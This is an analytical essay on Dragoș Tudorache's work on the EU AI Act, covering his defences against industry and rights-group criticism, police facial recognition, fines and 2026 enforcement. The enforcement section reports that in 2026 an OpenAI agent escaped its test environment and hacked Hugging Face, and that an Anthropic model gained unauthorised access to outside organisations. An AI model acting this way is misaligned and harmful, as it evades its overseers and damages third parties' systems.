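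The dangers he described came from people. At CSIS he spoke of governments using AI "to control society, to control citizens". In October 2023 he wanted accountability for powerful models "because of their capacity to be used for good and bad". Burcă reports that in May 2026 he told teenagers to view AI with optimism, but with clear rules. On this evidence, he wanted to regulate powerful models because many people would depend on them or could misuse them, though he may have had other worries in private.

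The AI Act comes closer to addressing existential risk than Tudorache did in public. Its preamble mentions problems with controlling models that do not follow human intentions, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists "loss of control" among the systemic risks, along with chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

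Some critics thought this kind of worry was itself a problem. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (2023), O'Shaughnessy, then at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argued that predictions of superintelligence rest on several doubtful assumptions, including that more data and computing power will keep producing better systems. He argued that politicians have limited time and money, and that attention to a hypothetical machine leaves less of each for privacy, bias and unreliable products. He noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had proposed licences for future models while avoiding difficult questions about the ones already on sale. O'Shaughnessy also feared that treating AI as a security matter would move decisions into forums that civil rights groups cannot enter.

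Tudorache does not seem to have answered this argument directly, but much of what he negotiated addresses it. The model rules covered products already on the market, and he told the Associated Press that developers would have to make "a significant effort to document the copyrighted material" in their training data. In October 2023 he named police use of facial recognition as a main dispute alongside foundation models, so foundation models had not displaced facial recognition in the negotiations.

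The dates on which the rules take effect make the objection look stronger. The Commission can already enforce the duties on powerful models, while those for hiring and credit systems will not apply until December 2027. The EU's stated reasons for that delay had nothing to do with superintelligence, but the delay still affects the rules for everyday harms. However, O'Shaughnessy's case against planning for loss of control is weaker now, because laboratories lost control of AI agents during tests in 2026.

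### The first enforcement test

The rules on AI models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The unit that evaluates models began with 36 staff (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). Tudorache argued in 2022 that a central European body could compete with companies for experts, but a unit this small will struggle to show that he was right.

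The first test came that summer from the laboratories' own experiments. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already in talks with both companies by 31 July.

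On 24 August, the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for those in the upper tier, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In September, a Commission spokesman told the laboratories to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall" a model, as quoted in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

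In 2023, Tudorache found the call for a pause alarmist. The tone in Brussels had changed by 2026, when Euronews ran the headline *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). Von der Leyen is president of the Commission, for which Tudorache now works.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's summary in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), both had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen did not name the companies in her speech that day, but said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. She considers the Act adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is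 Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

Constantin reports that some lawyers disagree because they think the Act's research exemption covers testing. The Act does exclude research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But it also requires providers in the upper tier to assess and reduce risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. The Commission can rely on that duty if the model was already on the market when the test went wrong, but its case is harder if the laboratory had never released the model.

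At CSIS, Tudorache had used two questions to decide whether a developer should be free of regulation: "Is that code on the market? Is it producing any effects?" He answered no to both, seeming to assume that software nobody sells can't affect anyone. But an unreleased model that breaks into another company's systems during a test does produce effects.

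## How did he defend the law against critics in Europe and the United States?

European companies told Tudorache that the AI Act would drive their industry abroad, and American politicians thought Europe had moved too fast. He answered both with arguments he still uses. Rights groups objected that the law let the police do too much. His defence against this objection was weaker, because he ended up justifying exceptions to a ban he had called for himself.

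### Does the law hold back innovation?

In June 2023, about two weeks after Parliament voted for its version of the Act, more than 150 executives signed *Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter to the EU institutions. They included the chief executives of Siemens and Renault, the three founders of the French AI company Mistral, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun. They warned that companies and investors would leave and that Europe would face a "critical productivity gap" with the United States.

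The executives' letter asked for something narrower than the pullback of proposed restrictions that Fortune (2023) reported. They accepted that the EU must enforce safety testing before a model's release, labels on AI-generated content and a duty of care for developers. They mainly objected that Parliament would regulate foundation models heavily "regardless of their use cases". They wanted the law to state broad principles and leave the details to an EU body of experts, which could keep revising them. In 2022 Tudorache had also wanted duties to depend on use and a central European body to apply them, so the executives were partly defending a position he had recently given up.

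He replied to this kind of criticism at the Cannes festival in February 2024, where some speakers said the Act could stifle innovation. According to IoT World Today, he saw "no tension between protection and innovation" and said "It's not a zero-sum game." He argued that businesses need citizens' trust because people will not take up AI without it. He also pointed to the exemptions for open-source development and the special rules for small companies.

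Trust matters most to companies that sell or use AI products, but the executives were worried about the cost of building models in Europe. A better answer was available to Tudorache: a developer that moves to California must still follow the Act if it sells in Europe. By then the negotiators had also reserved the heaviest duties for the most powerful models, which partly addressed the executives' complaint.

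His tone had changed since 2021, when he called the burden on businesses "the ultimate test" of the draft. He had also told Science|Business that people would say "all the good and the bad stuff" about the AI law that they said about the GDPR. By the time he spoke in Cannes, he was defending a law he had negotiated rather than judging the Commission's draft. He also listed relief for small companies there, which shows that he still took the burden seriously. But his claim of "no tension" goes too far, because a law can help innovation overall and still make some useful products more expensive or slower to develop.

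Two months later he told *MIT Technology Review* that the Act offered a blueprint for setting boundaries "while also leaving room for innovation". According to Romania Insider's summary, the Act would also help businesses by giving them a predictable path forward. The EU has since made that path less predictable by postponing the main high-risk duties only weeks before they were due to apply.

### Voluntary promises and the charge of haste

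When Tudorache visited Washington in September 2023, the White House was relying on voluntary commitments from AI companies. He told Axios that these were a good start but that they "will not suffice", because they left the public dependent on companies' self-discipline and "their own moral compass".

Tudorache cited social media as evidence that voluntary commitments were not enough. The EU had expected a code of conduct on misinformation to suffice, he said, but learned after six or seven years that "solely with voluntary compliance you're not achieving anything". In his May 2026 conversation with teenagers, which Burcă published, he made the same argument about a different code, on terrorist propaganda. The platforms had all made "beautiful promises", but ten years later "they were not doing enough". This second claim is more careful, since doing too little is different from achieving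 nothing. Either version supports a reasonable comparison with AI, because safety costs money, a company that keeps its promise may fall behind one that does not, and a regulator relying only on promises cannot make either company act.

The Act still uses codes of practice. The European Parliament's press release on the December 2023 deal, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, explains that makers of the most powerful models may rely on these codes to comply until European standards exist. But a company that ignores the code must still meet its legal duty.

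US Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer said after a meeting with technology executives that the EU had gone too fast. Tudorache replied, "I think we moved just in time." He added that the Senate was now having the conversations the European Parliament had held three years earlier, and said, "I don't want to sound arrogant, but that's just a fact."

Events have supported both men. The Commission's power to enforce the model rules began within weeks of the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Europe would not have had that power if it had legislated more slowly. But the standards for high-risk systems were not ready in time. Constantin (2026), in *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework*, reported that Clegg, Meta's former head of global affairs, had similarly mixed views. He called the Act a "dog's dinner" that Europe had built before ChatGPT, but he also wanted outside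 checks on the laboratories.

When Axios also asked about lobbying, Tudorache said that Parliament had consulted everyone for nine months, that "Big Tech tried to muscle in", and that no lobby had dictated the result. This was a fair account of Parliament's position on the models, which it had regulated over the companies' objections, but it left out the pressure European companies would soon apply through their governments. Mistral opened a lobbying office in Brussels that summer and put Cédric O, a former French digital minister, in charge of EU relations. According to Social Europe, O had helped initiate the executives' letter and played a key role in turning the French government against regulating foundation models.

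In November 2023, Parliament's negotiators reportedly ended a meeting early because France and Germany wanted the rules on AI models withdrawn. Kai Zenner, adviser to Axel Voss, told an IAPP conference that when he left the room, he would have given the Act at most a 10% chance of passing. Tudorache told the same conference that there were "strong forces at play". The rules survived, and Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach had prevailed.

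### Police use of facial recognition

In early 2022, Tudorache opposed a ban on live facial recognition in public places, saying that the police had a legitimate use for the technology. By September he supported the ban. "The mood has changed," he told Politico, according to Biometric Update's *EU parliament majority now in favor of banning AI surveillance in public*. His liberal group had concluded that exceptions for the police would be very hard to control. In June 2023, Parliament endorsed a blanket ban by 335 votes to 235, according to Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso (2023).

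On 23 October 2023, twelve rights organisations wrote to Tudorache and Benifei asking them to keep to that position. The letter, Amnesty International's *Parliament must stand strong on AI Act fundamental rights protections* (2023), also covered predictive policing, migration and national security. The signatories wrote that if the rapporteurs gave way on these, two and a half years of work "will have been for nothing". In his interview with Fleming-Jones, published the same day, Tudorache called for a hard ban but also said that no institution could afford "to negotiate from red line positions".

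He was already preparing to compromise. On 3 November the two rapporteurs' offices circulated a draft that would allow live facial recognition under strict conditions, according to ID Tech Wire's *Compromise AI Act Would Drop Biometric Ban* (2023). Later that month he told the IAPP that Parliament's position had not changed. This was technically true, since Parliament had not voted again, but it gave the public little idea of where the talks were heading.

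During the final talks in December, the governments asked for still wider police powers. Henning's *The Member States' Wish List* cites a Euractiv report that Tudorache seemed to support these demands for a time, while Benifei opposed them. The report is second-hand and does not specify which demands he supported. Parliament's team eventually agreed on a counter-offer with more bans.

The rights groups got some of what they had asked for:

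| Request in the October letter | The adopted Act |
|---|---|
| Ban live facial recognition in public | Police may use it to find victims, prevent terrorist attacks or locate suspects in listed serious crimes, normally with prior authorisation |
| Ban emotion recognition | Ban only at work and in education, with medical and safety exceptions |
| Ban predictive policing | Ban only on predicting that a person will offend solely from profiling or personality traits |
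| Ban biometric sorting of people | Ban on inferring sensitive traits such as race, religion or political opinion |
| Ban exports of such systems | No export ban |
| Remove the national security exemption | Exemption kept |
| Make police and migration systems public | Registration mostly in a database section closed to the public |
| Keep fundamental rights impact assessments | Duty for public bodies and for some banking and insurance uses |

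After the deal, Tudorache told reporters that "we never sought to deny law enforcement" the tools it needs, as The Irish Times' *EU agrees ‘historic’ deal with world’s first laws to regulate AI* (2023) reported. This was true of most police technology, but Parliament had voted to ban police from using live facial recognition, and Tudorache had argued for the ban. In Parliament's press release, he promised strong safeguards against "any abuses of technology by public authorities", which is hard to reconcile with an exemption for national security.

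Ella Jakubowska of European Digital Rights, one of the groups behind the October letter, said that the EU had for the first time "taken steps to legalize live public facial recognition", in remarks that Truthout reprinted. Whether her criticism holds depends on what would have happened without the Act. Data protection law already restricted the technology, and the Act's list of permitted uses may encourage governments to adopt it. However, the Act does not authorise any police force to use it. A government that wants live facial recognition must still pass a national law, which can be stricter than the Act.

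Criticism also came from Tudorache's own group. In January 2024 the German liberal Svenja Hahn objected that the final wording let the police use facial recognition on recorded footage without court approval, according to Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an ‘attack on civil rights’*. She said this was not in the December agreement.

Tudorache told *MIT Technology Review* in April 2024 that he had no regrets. He gave his fullest defence of compromise two years later, when he told the teenagers that political courage includes being willing "to yield, to negotiate" to reach a goal. He had to concede something because the governments could have blocked the whole law. The need to compromise explains why he accepted exceptions, but it doesn't explain why he denied having sought a full ban.

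### Influence abroad

In 2021 Tudorache expected the Act to become a global standard like the GDPR. He told Science|Business that the EU was producing a model that "can't be ignored – not even by China". He said Chinese companies with global ambitions would have to take account of it, and some people in China might even wonder "which way is better".

He was more modest at CSIS in 2022. Europeans liked to think they were "bestowing models upon the world", he said, but this time they had to "look at the Brussels effect differently". The Brussels effect is the tendency of EU rules to become the standard elsewhere because companies want access to the EU market. He wanted Europe and the United States to agree on basic values and technical standards, but accepted that their laws would differ. European and American companies could then build AI to similar standards, even if only Europe had a general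 AI law.

By early 2024 he was again predicting a Brussels effect, in an interview with IR Magazine that its sister publication Governance Intelligence carried. He also expected similar laws abroad because people in other countries had become aware of the risks too and wanted action. This second reason makes the Brussels effect harder to test, because a country that regulates AI to meet its own voters' demands may pass a law that resembles the EU's without being influenced by it.

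The evidence for his claim about China is thin. In April 2026 a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai published *The EU AI Act's First Revision* (2026), an analysis of the EU's plans to amend the law. This shows that Chinese scholars are following the Act, but it isn't evidence that China is copying it. The EU's power over foreign companies is clearer, since it sent its first requests for information to more than 30 AI providers. But a company can answer these requests without changing what it does outside the EU.

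His predictions about the United States have been less accurate. He told Axios in 2023 that American rules would end up "not very different from ours", though divided by sector. In September 2026 the White House official Michael Kratsios launched the Carolina Principles, which urge governments not to create new AI rules or regulators. *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, responded by arguing that the United States reaches similar protections through courts and state laws. Her argument resembles Tudorache's view in 2022 that the form of the rules could differ. But the article's main American example is a settlement over teenagers' use of Instagram and Facebook, which provides little evidence about rules for AI.

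In March 2025, lawmakers who had helped shape the Act feared that the EU would weaken it under pressure from US technology companies and the Trump administration, according to Meyer (2025).

Still, interest in international oversight has spread beyond the EU. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Finland and Norway led an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety, and that 20 other countries signed it. This fits Tudorache's second reason better than it fits the Brussels effect.

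### Fines and implementation

Tudorache told IR Magazine that the law had "very sharp teeth", with fines of up to 7 percent of global annual revenue or €40 million, whichever is higher. The adopted law does set 7 percent, but the fixed amount is €35 million. He seems to have quoted Parliament's earlier position, since its June 2023 text set €40 million.

The top rate also applies only to banned practices. Most other breaches carry a maximum of €15 million or 3% of revenue, and the limit for small and medium-sized companies is the lower of the two amounts. His mistake doesn't affect the largest companies, because 7% of revenue exceeds €40 million once revenue passes about €571 million.

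He was more cautious about whether governments would apply the law well. In Cannes he said the challenge was to make member states understand the law's "setup, mindset and spirit". That May he discussed enforcement problems like those of the GDPR on Kevin Werbach's podcast *The Road to Accountable AI*, according to the episode summary. On the CSIS podcast in September 2024, the discussion of the AI Office's future lasted about 17 minutes, longer than the one on balancing innovation and regulation.

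The slow appointment of national authorities confirmed his warning about member states. But by October 2026, Uuk reports, critics were also attacking the Commission over the pace and resources of its own enforcement. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, but the complaint weakens Tudorache's case for central enforcement.

### The 2026 amendments

Business pressure continued after the Act became law. In July 2025, almost 50 heads of European companies asked the EU to pause the Act's implementation, according to heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*. They got part of what they wanted when the 2026 amendments delayed the high-risk duties. The European Parliament approved the changes in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, up from 23 at first reading in March.

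In Amnesty International's *Safeguard the AI Act*, rights groups had opposed reopening the law. The amendments did add one protection, a ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and on "nudifier" tools, which make fake nude images of real people. The ban applies from December 2026, according to Hogan Lovells (2026), and the law still regulates AI systems according to their level of risk.

When Tudorache spoke to the teenagers in May, he again argued for binding rules by comparing AI with cars and aircraft. He said people drive at more than 100 kilometres an hour because they trust the rules on brakes and seat belts, and that those rules have not stopped carmakers from innovating. He did not mention the amendments, which his employer, the Commission, had proposed and which had not yet been adopted.

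The comparison with carmakers supports Tudorache's general point that regulated industries can innovate. But carmakers know which tests a brake has to pass, while AI companies were still waiting for many of the technical standards they needed.

He also said people should feel safer in Europe than in the United States, because AI systems sold in Europe come with "certain guarantees". His example was a bank that uses an algorithm to set the interest rate on a loan. The Act's requirements for credit scoring did not yet apply when he said this and still do not.

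He told the teenagers that Europeans can also "seek redress" for harm an algorithm causes them. The Act lets people complain to a regulator, but it does not set up a system of compensation. The Commission had proposed a separate law on AI liability and then dropped it. In October 2026 Benifei discussed the gaps this had left and the case for a new European approach in an interview with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*
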